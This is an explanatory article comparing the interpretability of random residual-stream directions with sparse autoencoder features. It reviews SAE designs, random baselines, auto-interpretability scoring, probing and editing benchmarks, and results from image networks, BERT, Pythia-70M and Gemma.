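# Are Random Directions in a Transformer's Residual Stream as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoder Features?

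## What is being compared, and how is interpretability scored?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to split those activations into parts that people can name. Each part corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. One direction might be strongly active wherever a text refers to a court case, and another on words that begin with "w". SAEs are a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning concerned with explaining how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

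Judging SAE directions requires a comparison with random directions, which might also seem meaningful. A language model's activations already have a lot of structure, and a second language model asked what a few text snippets have in common will nearly always propose an answer. If random directions seemed meaningful as often as SAE directions do, a high interpretability score would not be evidence that SAE training had found anything.

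Published results on this question look contradictory. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) reported that random directions scored well below SAE directions, at least in the earlier layers of a small model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that the best SAEs built with random parts came close to ordinary SAEs on most of the usual tests. The results differ partly because "random" refers to a different experiment in each paper, and partly because some tests examine an SAE's encoder and others its decoder.

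### The residual stream and its directions

A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). It keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer reads this vector, computes an update and adds it to the vector. After the last layer, the model uses the vector to predict the next token. The vector has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, a small open model that Cunningham and colleagues used for much of their work, and 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model used in many of the later experiments.

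A direction is a vector $v$ of length 1 in this space. Its activation on a token with residual-stream vector $x$ is the dot product $v \cdot x$, which is large and positive when $x$ points the same way as $v$, zero when they are perpendicular, and negative when they point in opposing directions. Any direction, including a random one, has an activation on every token, so one can sort the tokens by activation and look for a pattern among those with the highest activations.

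The obvious directions to try first are the coordinate axes, which correspond to the individual entries of the vector. They are a sensible guess in some parts of a network, such as inside an MLP, the part of a layer that applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, because each coordinate there is a neuron. Even there, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

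There is even less reason to favour the axes of the residual stream. Layers read from it and write to it through matrices that mix its coordinates freely. If one rotated the whole stream and adjusted those matrices to match, the model would compute the same outputs, apart from some details of normalisation, even though every axis would point in a different direction. Cunningham and colleagues note, however, that transformers show some tendency to store information along individual axes. Researchers suspect this is a side effect of Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights in training.

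There is also a problem of room. A space of 2,304 dimensions holds only 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably keeps track of far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model copes by giving its features directions that are not quite perpendicular, so that it can have many more features than dimensions:

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j, \qquad m \gg n$$

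Here $n$ is the number of dimensions, the $f_j$ are the feature directions and the $a_j$ are their strengths on one token. The drawback is interference, since an active feature also has a small component along its neighbours' directions. Interference stays low partly because almost all the $a_j$ are zero on any given token, so few features can interfere. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly orthogonal. In 2,304 dimensions, two of them typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.02.

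Superposition remains a hypothesis about trained models. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether a model is composed of such features or whether they are a convenient description after the fact. But if something like the formula holds, finding the features means recovering the $f_j$ from a large sample of the $x$, a problem that mathematicians call sparse dictionary learning. Training an SAE is an approximate approach to this problem that takes little compute.

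### The two vectors of an SAE latent

An SAE first turns the residual-stream vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original vector from that list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first line is the encoder and the second the decoder. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, a candidate for one of the model's features. The function $\sigma$ produces the zeros. In the original design it is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Training then adjusts both matrices and both bias vectors to minimise

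$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\right]$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second a penalty on the total size of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. Newer designs reach sparsity by other routes. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and discards the rest, a BatchTopK SAE applies the same quota to a whole batch of tokens at once, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for every latent.

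Two numbers summarise how an SAE does at this job. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction captures:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x]\rVert_2^2}$$

An SAE that ignored its input and always output the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B each have 73,728 latents, 32 for each dimension of the residual stream, and an L0 between 80 and 320.

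The sparse autoencoder's training loss has no term for meaning. Researchers hope that the sparse description of the activations with the lowest loss will use the model's own features, and they use interpretability scores to check this independently of the loss.

Each latent has an encoder vector, which is its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, and a decoder vector, which is its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The latent fires when the dot product of its encoder vector with $x$, plus a bias, exceeds zero (or a threshold, in the newer designs). When it fires with strength $z_j$, the decoder adds $z_j$ times the decoder vector to the reconstruction. People who speak of "the direction" of an SAE feature usually mean the decoder vector, as Bricken and colleagues do.

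The best vector for detecting a feature when other features may be present can differ from the vector that represents it. Suppose two features in a plane have the directions $f_1 = (1, 0)$ and $f_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and only the second is present, so that $x = (0.6, 0.8)$. A latent that reads with $f_1$ gets a dot product of 0.6, which is a false positive. A latent that reads with $(1, -0.75)$ gets 0, and it gets 1 when only the first feature is present. Adding a bias of −0.6 to the first latent would also remove the false positive, but it would reduce correct detections from 1 to 0.4.

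Cunningham and colleagues tied the encoder and decoder weights, so the same vector both detects a feature and defines it. They did this because they expected the two directions to be the same or nearly so. Many later SAEs learn the two directions separately. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), the most widely used suite of SAE tests, starts the decoder as a copy of the encoder and lets the two diverge during training.

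### Six meanings of "random"

Experimenters have put the randomness in several places. The table gives the main versions and what each leaves for training to adjust.

| Baseline | Random part | What training still sets |
|---|---|---|
| Raw random direction | The direction | Nothing |
| Random direction with a threshold | The direction | Nothing, though the experimenter tunes a cut-off |
| Frozen decoder | The vectors that latents write | Encoder vectors and biases |
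| Frozen encoder | The vectors that latents read with | Thresholds and decoder vectors |
| Soft-frozen decoder | The starting point of each decoder vector | Encoder vectors and biases, plus small turns of each decoder vector |
| SAE on a random-weight transformer | The language model's own parameters | The entire SAE |

Cunningham and colleagues used raw random directions and set negative activations to zero to match SAE latents, which are never negative. The two still differ in how often they are active. A direction without a bias is active everywhere on one side of a plane through the origin, which can easily be half of all tokens. An SAE latent has a bias, in practice a negative one, so it is active only in a smaller region farther from the origin. Cunningham and colleagues checked whether this difference explained the SAE's advantage by letting only a fixed number of directions be active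 at once, but they did this for directions from principal component analysis and independent component analysis, not for the random ones.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) supplies the missing version, a random SAE whose latents are as sparse on average as those of a trained one. Chanin gave an SAE random weights and tuned a single threshold, shared by all 16,384 latents, until L0 reached 124.5, compared with 124.7 for the trained SAE. Nothing else in the random SAE was fitted to the data.

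The three frozen designs come from Korznikov and colleagues. For the soft-frozen decoder and the frozen encoder, they drew random vectors uniformly from the unit sphere. For the frozen decoder, they tried two recipes and reported the better one in their main results. In the better one, they drew each vector from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as real activations, estimated on 100,000 tokens, and rescaled it to length 1. These random vectors therefore tend to point towards the directions in which the model's activations vary most.

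In the soft-frozen design, training can rotate each decoder vector up to about 37 degrees from its starting direction, which keeps their cosine similarity at 0.8 or above. After every training step, the procedure pushes back any vector that has moved further. In the frozen-encoder design, the ranking of tokens by raw dot product is fixed from the start, and training sets only the cutoff. Each latent therefore fires much like Chanin's random direction with a threshold. The trained decoder affects what the latent adds to the reconstruction.

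The last row of the table concerns a different question. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained ordinary SAEs on language models that had learned little or nothing. Some of these models were Pythia checkpoints saved before the first training step. Others were trained models whose weight matrices they had replaced with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, either including or excluding the embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens on entry. A final control kept the trained model but replaced every token's embedding with a fresh noise vector, so the same token got a different vector each time it appeared. The SAEs were fully trained in all these experiments, but the first two kinds of model had no learned computation for the SAE directions to reflect.

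Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, started with random directions and adjusted them step by step to raise their interpretability scores. According to Bau Lab's course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, the adjusted directions averaged 0.718 in one layer, compared with 0.147 for the neurons there. These scores reflect the optimisation, so they have little bearing on how interpretable unadjusted random directions are.

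### Scoring a description

Auto-interpretability scores are based on the idea that if a direction has a simple meaning, a short description of it should let a reader predict where it activates. Since nobody can do this by hand for tens of thousands of directions, language models write the descriptions and make the predictions.

The oldest variant, simulation scoring, comes from Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, who designed it for single neurons. Cunningham and colleagues adapted it to directions in the residual stream. They recorded a direction's activation on every token of 50,000 text fragments, each 64 tokens long, and rescaled the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. They showed GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest activations, along with the rescaled values, and asked for an explanation. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the activation on each token of ten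 other fragments, five high-activating and five random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

A made-up case shows the steps. Say a latent's top fragments include "two hundred grams of flour", "a kilo of potatoes" and "half an ounce of saffron", with activations of 8 to 10 on "grams", "kilo" and "ounce". The explainer model proposes "units of weight". The simulator model must now predict activations on two new fragments, "three kilograms of brown rice" and "paid one pound for parking", treating each word as one token:

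| | three | kilograms | of | brown | rice | paid | one | pound | for | parking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "units of weight" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "numbers" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The description "units of weight" correctly predicts a response to "kilograms", but it fails to predict a weak response to "rice" and wrongly predicts a strong one to "pound", which here means money. The correlation across the ten tokens is 0.78. If the explainer had described the number words instead, the correlation would have been −0.26. The chance level is 0, and real scores sometimes fall below it. Among the first five latents of one SAE, Cunningham and colleagues report scores of 0.55 for "instances of the letter 'W'" and words beginning with it, 0.19 for legal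 terms and −0.11 for "actions performed by a subject or object".

Mixing top fragments with random ones inflates the score because high activations are easy to predict. The scores were considerably lower when the authors used random fragments alone. They kept the mixture because ten fragments contain only 640 tokens, and a random sample that small would often include no strong activations.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, raised a more basic objection to simulation. An SAE latent is inactive on almost all tokens, so most of the information about it lies in whether it fires. A good description should therefore work as a yes-or-no classifier. They proposed two tests of how well a description does this, both at least five times cheaper than simulation.

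In detection, the judge model reads whole sequences and picks out those that should activate the latent. The paper's example is a latent for the American football position "tight end". The judge should accept a sentence about the Patriots' tight end and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. In fuzzing, some tokens in each sequence are already highlighted, and the judge decides whether they are the right ones. For the made-up latent described earlier, highlighting "three" in a sentence about kilograms of rice would be wrong.

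Fuzzing and detection have different weaknesses. A description that names the right tokens but gets the context wrong can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Fuzzing scores agreed best with human ratings of 81 descriptions, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

The chance level of a classification score depends on the mix of test items, which differs between papers. Korznikov and colleagues test each latent on 50 sequences that activate it and 50 that do not, and report the judge's accuracy. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues use four activating sequences and ten random ones. A judge that answered "no" every time would score 0.50 on the first mix and 0.71 on the second. A judge that recognised half the activating sequences and never raised a false alarm would score 0.75 on the first and 0.86 on the second. An accuracy of 0.7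 is therefore well above chance on the first mix but no better than always answering "no" on the second. The random-weight SAE that Chanin matched for L0 scored 0.694 under the SAEBench procedure, about the same as a judge that always answers "no".

Heap and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting fuzzing as an AUROC, the probability that the judge ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Chance is 0.5 regardless of the ratio of correct to incorrect examples, and their noise-fed control scored close to that.

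All these scores depend on the description as well as the latent, so a clear latent with a poor description scores low. In comparisons with random directions, a low score may therefore mean that the direction has no simple pattern or that the explainer missed a real one. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* tries to remove this problem by dropping the written description.

### Probing for known concepts and editing facts

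Sparse probing starts with a concept that people have already labelled, such as the profession in a biography, the language of a speech, or the sentiment of a product review. Karvonen and colleagues run the labelled texts through the language model and the SAE, and average each latent's activation over the tokens of each text. They pick the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples, train a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) on those latents alone, and measure its accuracy on held-out texts. With $k = 1$, a high score means that a single latent closely matches the concept. The suite covers 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets.

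Korznikov and colleagues put random guessing at 0.50. That baseline is easy to beat, because the procedure uses the labels to search the whole dictionary for the best latents, and some of the tens of thousands of latents will track a concept by luck. Chanin's random-weight SAE scored 0.744 on a reduced set of datasets with $k = 5$. Karvonen and colleagues scored 0.65 on Gemma-2-2B without an SAE, by probing the raw coordinates of the residual stream.

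Unlike auto-interpretability and probing, *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) involves changing the model's activations. It is a general benchmark for interpretability methods that tests whether a method can isolate one fact and alter it. In the SAEBench version, the SAE encodes the residual stream at the last token of two names, such as Paris and Tokyo. A learned mask selects which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris. The decoder turns the edited latents back into a residual-stream vector, which replaces the original Paris vector, and the model continues its computation. If the mask targets the country, the model should now place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The cause score measures how often the target attribute changes as intended, the isolation score measures how often the other attributes stay the same, and the final score is their average. The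 test covers cities and Nobel laureates, with three attributes each.

RAVEL has no single chance level. An edit that changed nothing would score 0 on cause and close to 1 on isolation, averaging about 0.5. An SAE can score lower because its reconstruction replaces the original vector, and a bad reconstruction damages attributes that the edit should leave unchanged. This is presumably why the random-weight SAE scored only 0.291 in Chanin's tests. At the upper end, a supervised method that Karvonen and colleagues trained on the same task scored 0.87.

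Paulo and colleagues propose another score, intervention scoring, for latents whose inputs follow no clear pattern but whose effect on the output is clear, such as one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. They alter the latent while the model writes, give the resulting text to a second model, and measure how much more probable the description of the effect is given this text than given ordinary text. A score of 0 means no increase. They compare interventions only at equal strength, measured by how far each shifts the model's predictions, because a strong enough push on any direction makes the output monotonous and therefore easy to describe.

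### Which half of the SAE each score tests

Bricken and colleagues set two separate requirements for a feature: people should be able to interpret when it is active and how it affects later computation. The first concerns the encoder vector and the second the decoder vector. To test which scores depend on which vector, Chanin shuffled the decoder vectors of a public SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, so that every latent fired exactly as before but wrote another latent's vector into the reconstruction. The auto-interpretability score stayed at 0.790, and sparse probing with five latents went from 0.858 to 0.857. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290, the level of the fully random SAE.

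The first two results follow from how the scores work. The explainer sees which tokens activate a latent, the judge predicts which others will, and the probe takes the latents' activations as its input, so none of them uses the decoder vector. This hardly matters for a raw random direction, which is a single vector. It matters a great deal for an SAE with a frozen decoder, because the random vectors are in the decoder, while the auto-interpretability score depends on a description of what activates the encoder vector, which is still trained.

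## Are untrained random directions as interpretable as SAE features?

In most language-model experiments that compare the two, raw random directions score clearly worse than SAE features. The main exception is the last layer of Pythia-70M, where the difference nearly disappears. The suspicion that random directions might do equally well is older than SAEs and began with experiments on image networks in which researchers looked only at the few inputs with the highest activations.

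### Random directions in image networks

Researchers commonly interpreted a unit in an image classifier by collecting the images that activated it most and looking for what they had in common. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, did the same for random directions. They searched a set of held-out images for those with the largest dot product $\phi(x) \cdot v$, where $\phi(x)$ is a layer's activations on an image $x$ and $v$ is a direction in activation space. They did this both for $v$ along a coordinate axis, which picks out a single unit, and for randomly drawn $v$. They tested a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and AlexNet, a classifier of photographs.

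Both kinds of direction produced rows of similar-looking images. The digits that most activated one unit were nearly all 2s, and the paper described the unit as sensitive to an upper round stroke or a lower straight one. The top digits for one random direction were also 2s, and the paper described that direction as sensitive to a lower left loop. It found "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations" of them, and suggested that meaning resides in the space of activations as a whole rather than in its axes.

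This is weak evidence. Szegedy and colleagues judged the rows by eye, without a score, and showed only four units and four random directions for the digits. MNIST is also an easy case. A network trained to separate ten digits will tend to place images of the same digit close together, so the images farthest along almost any direction are likely to show only one or two digits, and any ten images of a 2 have some stroke in common. Szegedy and colleagues also pointed out that this kind of analysis does not explain how the network behaves on the rest of its inputs.

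Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, took this finding as their default assumption and tested it with a score. They used images in which people had labelled the pixels with any of 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each unit $k$ they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of image locations. They then compared the region above the threshold, $M_k$, with the region $L_c$ that people had labelled with a concept $c$, adding up pixels over the whole data set:

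$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

A unit counted as a detector of its best-matching concept if this ratio exceeded 0.04. This threshold is low. If a unit marked 1,000 pixels and people had labelled 1,000 pixels as "lamp", an overlap of 77 pixels would be enough. The paper reports that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

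They then applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. This replaced the 256 axes with random directions, all perpendicular to one another. The number of distinct concepts with a detector declined steadily as the rotation grew, and the full rotation reduced it by 80%. The rotated layer still contains the same information, because undoing the rotation before the next layer gives the same outputs. So the loss of detectors came entirely from the choice of directions. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the study, rotation significantly reduced interpretability in both of the networks tested.

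The 80% drop is in the number of different concepts detected, not the number of readable directions. If many random directions had all matched "sky", they would have counted only once, so the typical random direction may have lost less interpretability than the figure suggests.

The two studies probably disagree because they looked at different amounts of each direction's activity. Szegedy and colleagues looked at a handful of top images. *Network Dissection* includes every location in the top half percent, which is a great many in a large data set. A direction whose top ten images all contain lamps may respond to plenty of other things in that range.

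*Network Dissection* compared random directions with individual units in AlexNet. AlexNet applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, which can lead training to align concepts with the units' axes. A transformer does not apply such a function to the axes of its residual stream, so the 80% drop does not carry over to it.

### The interpretability illusion in BERT

The first careful comparison in a language model found no difference between random directions and coordinate axes. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a transformer from Google that produces a 768-number vector for each token. They took 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels, and computed the final-layer vector of the special token that stands for each whole sentence.

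They noticed the problem with a single coordinate, number 221. Its top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. Those from one of the Wikipedia sets described events on particular dates, including a collision during the Battle of Britain. Those from the novels described people pulling documents out of briefcases and business cards out of pockets. Someone who looked at only one source would have been confident in an interpretation that the next source contradicted.

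To see how common this was, the authors asked annotators whether sets of ten sentences contained a pattern. Each set was the top ten for a coordinate, the top ten for a random direction, or a random draw. Two annotators judged each set. They knew which source the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were top sentences or a random draw.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did | Sentences that fit the pattern |
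|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for one coordinate | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% | 6.8 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% | 6.9 |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% | 5.1 |

The last column averages over the sets in which the annotators found a pattern. The patterns ranged from topics such as military conflict to formal properties such as nested quotation marks or very long sentences. Coordinates had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources.

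With so few sets, the true rates for coordinates and random directions could differ by about 20 percentage points either way. But one would expect a tie here, because BERT's final-layer vector is the end of its residual stream, where the axes have little special status. This comparison is therefore nearly one between two groups of arbitrary directions. The tie is compatible with the result in *Network Dissection*, where the axes did have special status.

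For SAEs, the more relevant comparison is between random directions (82%) and random draws of sentences (14%). A direction's top sentences usually have something in common, so we learn little about the direction by finding a pattern in them. An SAE could beat random directions by at most 18 points on this test, even if all its features were perfectly clear. To distinguish SAE features from random directions, a test has to check whether the apparent pattern predicts activations on text that the person or model proposing it has not seen.

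### The direct test in Pythia-70M

Cunningham and colleagues ran such a test on features from SAEs they trained on the residual stream of Pythia-70M. Each SAE had 1,024 latents, two for each dimension. They computed simulation scores for 150 features from each layer, and did the same for 150 directions from each of four alternatives: random directions, the coordinate axes, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. ICA looks for directions along which the distribution of activations differs most from a bell curve.

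In the early layers the SAE features scored far higher than all four alternatives, but their lead shrank with depth. In layer 4, counting from 0, they were comparable to the ICA directions, and in layer 5, the last, they were only slightly better than the alternatives. ICA was the best of the alternatives overall. The coordinate axes were no more interpretable than random directions, as in BERT.

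One of their examples, an SAE feature active mostly on apostrophes, gives an idea of what a better direction looks like. Its weaker activations fall on similar tokens, such as other punctuation marks. They then looked for the coordinate axis that best represents an apostrophe. Apostrophes also make up a large share of that axis's highest activations, so someone who read only its top examples might give it the same label. But apostrophes account for very little of its activity in the middle and lower range, where it responds to other things. This axis was selected for its response to apostrophes and is not a random direction, but like the directions in BERT, it shows a clear pattern only in its highest activations.

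SAEs with fewer latents than the residual stream has dimensions scored about as high as larger ones, so the SAE's lead did not depend on having many latents. These small SAEs reconstruct the activations less accurately, so a larger dictionary helped by covering more of the activations with features of similar quality.

Cunningham and colleagues do not decide between two explanations for the near-tie in the last layer. SAEs may work less well there, or the scoring may, because it considers only the text that activates a feature, while features late in a model are often best explained by the tokens they make the model predict. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a last-layer feature that promotes closing parentheses. To describe it from its inputs, GPT-4 would have to identify that a parenthesis could close at that point in each text, and Bills and colleagues had found that GPT-4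 sometimes does poorly on patterns that concern the next or previous token. If the second explanation is right, the SAE features have low scores despite clear meanings, and the near-tie does not mean that random directions became more interpretable.

The SAE features still consistently beat the alternatives when Cunningham and colleagues tested on random fragments alone, again most clearly in the early layers, so the SAE's lead did not depend on including high-activating fragments. They think this test probably understates the lead. A feature that is active on one token in 500 would be active about once in the test's 640 tokens, leaving little activity to predict even with a perfect description, whereas a random direction is active on a large share of them.

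These scores are useful for ranking methods, but they don't prove that any given description is correct. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, by checking whether each neuron was active on all the texts that refer to the described concept and on no others. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates.

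### How a mixed score can hide the difference

In the same project's preliminary experiments earlier in 2023, the features of an early SAE for layer 2 of the residual stream scored no higher on average than the coordinate axes on the mixture of top and random fragments. The axes scored well above random directions, but that gap did not hold up in the later paper. But when the researchers scored the top and random fragments separately, the SAE features beat every alternative on both.

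This happens because some residual-stream directions stay strongly active through a whole fragment. A few of the axes did this in text that was mostly numbers. GPT-4 described them with phrases like "numeric values, sequences, and lists", which was enough for GPT-3.5 to predict high activations throughout the number-filled fragments and low ones elsewhere. The score is a correlation over all tokens together, so predictions that get each fragment's average level right score highly, even if they are no better than guesses within each fragment.

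A made-up example with five tokens from a top fragment and five from a random one shows how large the effect can be:

| | Top fragment | Random fragment | Correlation in top fragment | Correlation in random fragment | Correlation over all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad direction, actual | 8, 6, 7, 9, 5 | 1, 0, 2, 1, 1 | | | |
| Broad direction, predicted | 9, 9, 6, 8, 8 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |
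| SAE latent, actual | 0, 10, 0, 6, 0 | 0, 0, 3, 0, 0 | | | |
| SAE latent, predicted | 0, 8, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 6, 0, 2 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.73 |

The description of the broad direction doesn't help predict which tokens within a fragment have higher activations, yet it gets the higher overall score. The description of the latent locates most of the activity correctly, but its score gains little from the difference between fragments because the latent is inactive on most tokens even in its top fragment.

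*Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) describes a related weakness in mixed scores, which penalise predictions that are too low more than predictions that are too high and so tend to accept descriptions that are too broad. Detection scoring is similarly lenient because, as Paulo and colleagues note, the judge does not have to identify the active token in a sequence.

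It is unclear whether raw random directions benefit from this effect as much as the axes did, because in the preliminary experiment they scored lower than the axes even on the mixture. But the effect can only favour directions that stay active over long stretches of text, and a direction without a threshold is much more likely to do that than an SAE latent. So if SAE features have a small lead on a mixed score, their lead without this effect may be larger.

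### Adding a threshold to random directions

Part of the SAE's lead could come from the negative bias of its latents, which removes weak and noisy activations, rather than from their directions. The project's preliminary experiments tested this in an MLP layer of Pythia-70M, using an SAE with as many latents as the layer has neurons (2,048).

The researchers gave random directions a negative bias of proportional size, followed by a ReLU. This did not noticeably improve their mixed score, which remained well below that of the SAE features. The researchers also removed the bias from the SAE features, which still had a significantly higher mixed score than neurons and random directions. Most of the SAE features' lead therefore seems to have come from their directions. Without the bias, however, their descriptions became essentially useless for predicting activations in random fragments.

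The researchers suggested that the bias has two opposing effects. It makes a direction's active tokens a cleaner set, which helps GPT-4 describe them. But it also makes the top fragments harder to tell apart from the random ones, because the test uses only random fragments in which the direction is active somewhere, and with a high threshold these are more similar in content to the top fragments. A threshold could thus make a direction more interpretable without raising its mixed score, so the lack of a gain for random directions is weaker evidence than it first appears. The experiment also covered only one MLP layer and one SAE, with 40 to 150 features per method.

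The same experiments show that the choice of directions to score can affect the results. The researchers scored the first directions from each method. This selection is arbitrary for an SAE but not for PCA, which orders its directions by how much the activations vary along them. The first 30 or so PCA directions in the MLP layer tended to be highly interpretable, and the rest were no more interpretable than neurons.

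### Neurons and random latents in larger models

Most larger-scale comparisons use neurons, not random directions, as the baseline. Bills and colleagues scored all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses their data, the average score was 0.15, and about 1,000 neurons scored above 0.8. Scores fell with depth, as the SAE's lead did in Pythia-70M. Bau Lab reports that scores also dropped sharply as the model being studied got larger. Scores from one model are therefore a poor baseline for another, and a fair test needs SAE features and random directions from the same layer.

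Bills and colleagues optimised directions from random starting points, and the resulting directions scored higher than about 98.5% of the neurons, so high-scoring directions exist in that space. They needed an optimiser to find them, which suggests that such directions are uncommon among those drawn at random, but confirming this would require the scores of the starting directions.

Paulo and colleagues come closest to testing raw random directions in a modern model. As a baseline for SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 9B, they built a random, untrained SAE with 131,072 latents. Each latent's encoder vector has a random direction and length 1, and the decoder is a copy of the encoder. On every token, only the 50 latents with the largest dot products are active, which roughly matches the sparsity of the trained SAEs.

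They scored the descriptions by fuzzing and detection, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect examples, so random guessing would score about 0.50. The table gives the median scores.

| What the description refers to | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Trained SAE, 131,072 latents | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Trained SAE, about 16,000 latents | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Neurons, 32 most active per token | 0.62 | 0.59 |
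| Neurons, 256 most active per token | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Random SAE, 50 active latents per token | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Latents paired with the wrong descriptions | 0.51 | 0.51 |

On fuzzing, the random latents scored only 0.04 above the wrong descriptions, compared with 0.25 for the larger trained SAE. Three quarters of the random latents had fuzzing scores of 0.60 or lower, while three quarters of the trained latents had scores of 0.67 or higher. In Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size, neurons scored 0.54 to 0.55 on fuzzing, about the same as the random latents in Gemma, and an SAE scored 0.81.

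This gap is much wider than the BERT experiment suggests, and the choice of test examples probably explains much of the difference. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators the ten sentences with the highest activations. Paulo and colleagues sorted each latent's activating examples into ten groups by strength and tested its description on ten examples from each. If a random direction has a clear pattern only at the top of its range, a description of that pattern will fit the top group but few of the others.

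The method for making the random latents sparse could also affect the result. Only the 50 most active latents fire on each token, so the activation a latent needs to fire varies from token to token. In Chanin's 2026 random-weight SAE for Gemma-2-2B, by contrast, all the latents share one fixed threshold, and their auto-interpretability score was no better than that of a judge that always answers "no". Random directions therefore scored near chance with both methods.

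Both of these experiments test random directions with a threshold. There appears to be no 2025 or 2026 study that scores raw random directions, without a threshold, in a model larger than Pythia-70M. Korznikov and colleagues used larger models, but they trained the rest of each SAE around its random part. It is therefore unknown whether the near-tie in the last layer of Pythia-70M would recur in a model with several times as many layers, or whether it would hold under a score that accounts for a feature's effect on the output.

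## Why can a random direction look meaningful?

Random directions score close to chance in tests that cover their whole range of activation. People still see patterns in the examples that activate them most, and a search through many random directions usually finds one that helps predict a given concept. Much of this follows from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, where a random direction overlaps slightly with every feature of the model, and under some conditions these overlaps add up.

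### Signal and interference

An idealised case shows the rough sizes involved. Suppose the residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, as in Gemma-2-2B, and exactly 20 features are active on each token, all with strength 1. Suppose also that features activate independently and that their directions are isotropic, meaning spread evenly through the space. Real activations break all these assumptions, with consequences described below.

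Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, split the activation of a direction $v$ into a part that comes from the feature of interest and a part that comes from the others:

$$v \cdot x = \underbrace{(v \cdot f_1)\,a_1}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq 1} (v \cdot f_j)\,a_j}_{\text{interference}}$$

They add a third term for anything in $x$ that is not a feature, which is zero here.

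Two unrelated directions in this space have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude, and it is equally likely to be positive or negative. The contributions of the 19 other active features therefore partly cancel, and their sum is typically $\sqrt{19} \times 0.02 \approx 0.09$. A direction aligned with $f_1$ has an activation of 1 when the feature is present, give or take 0.09, so the feature is easy to detect. A typical random direction has the same interference but a signal of only 0.02.

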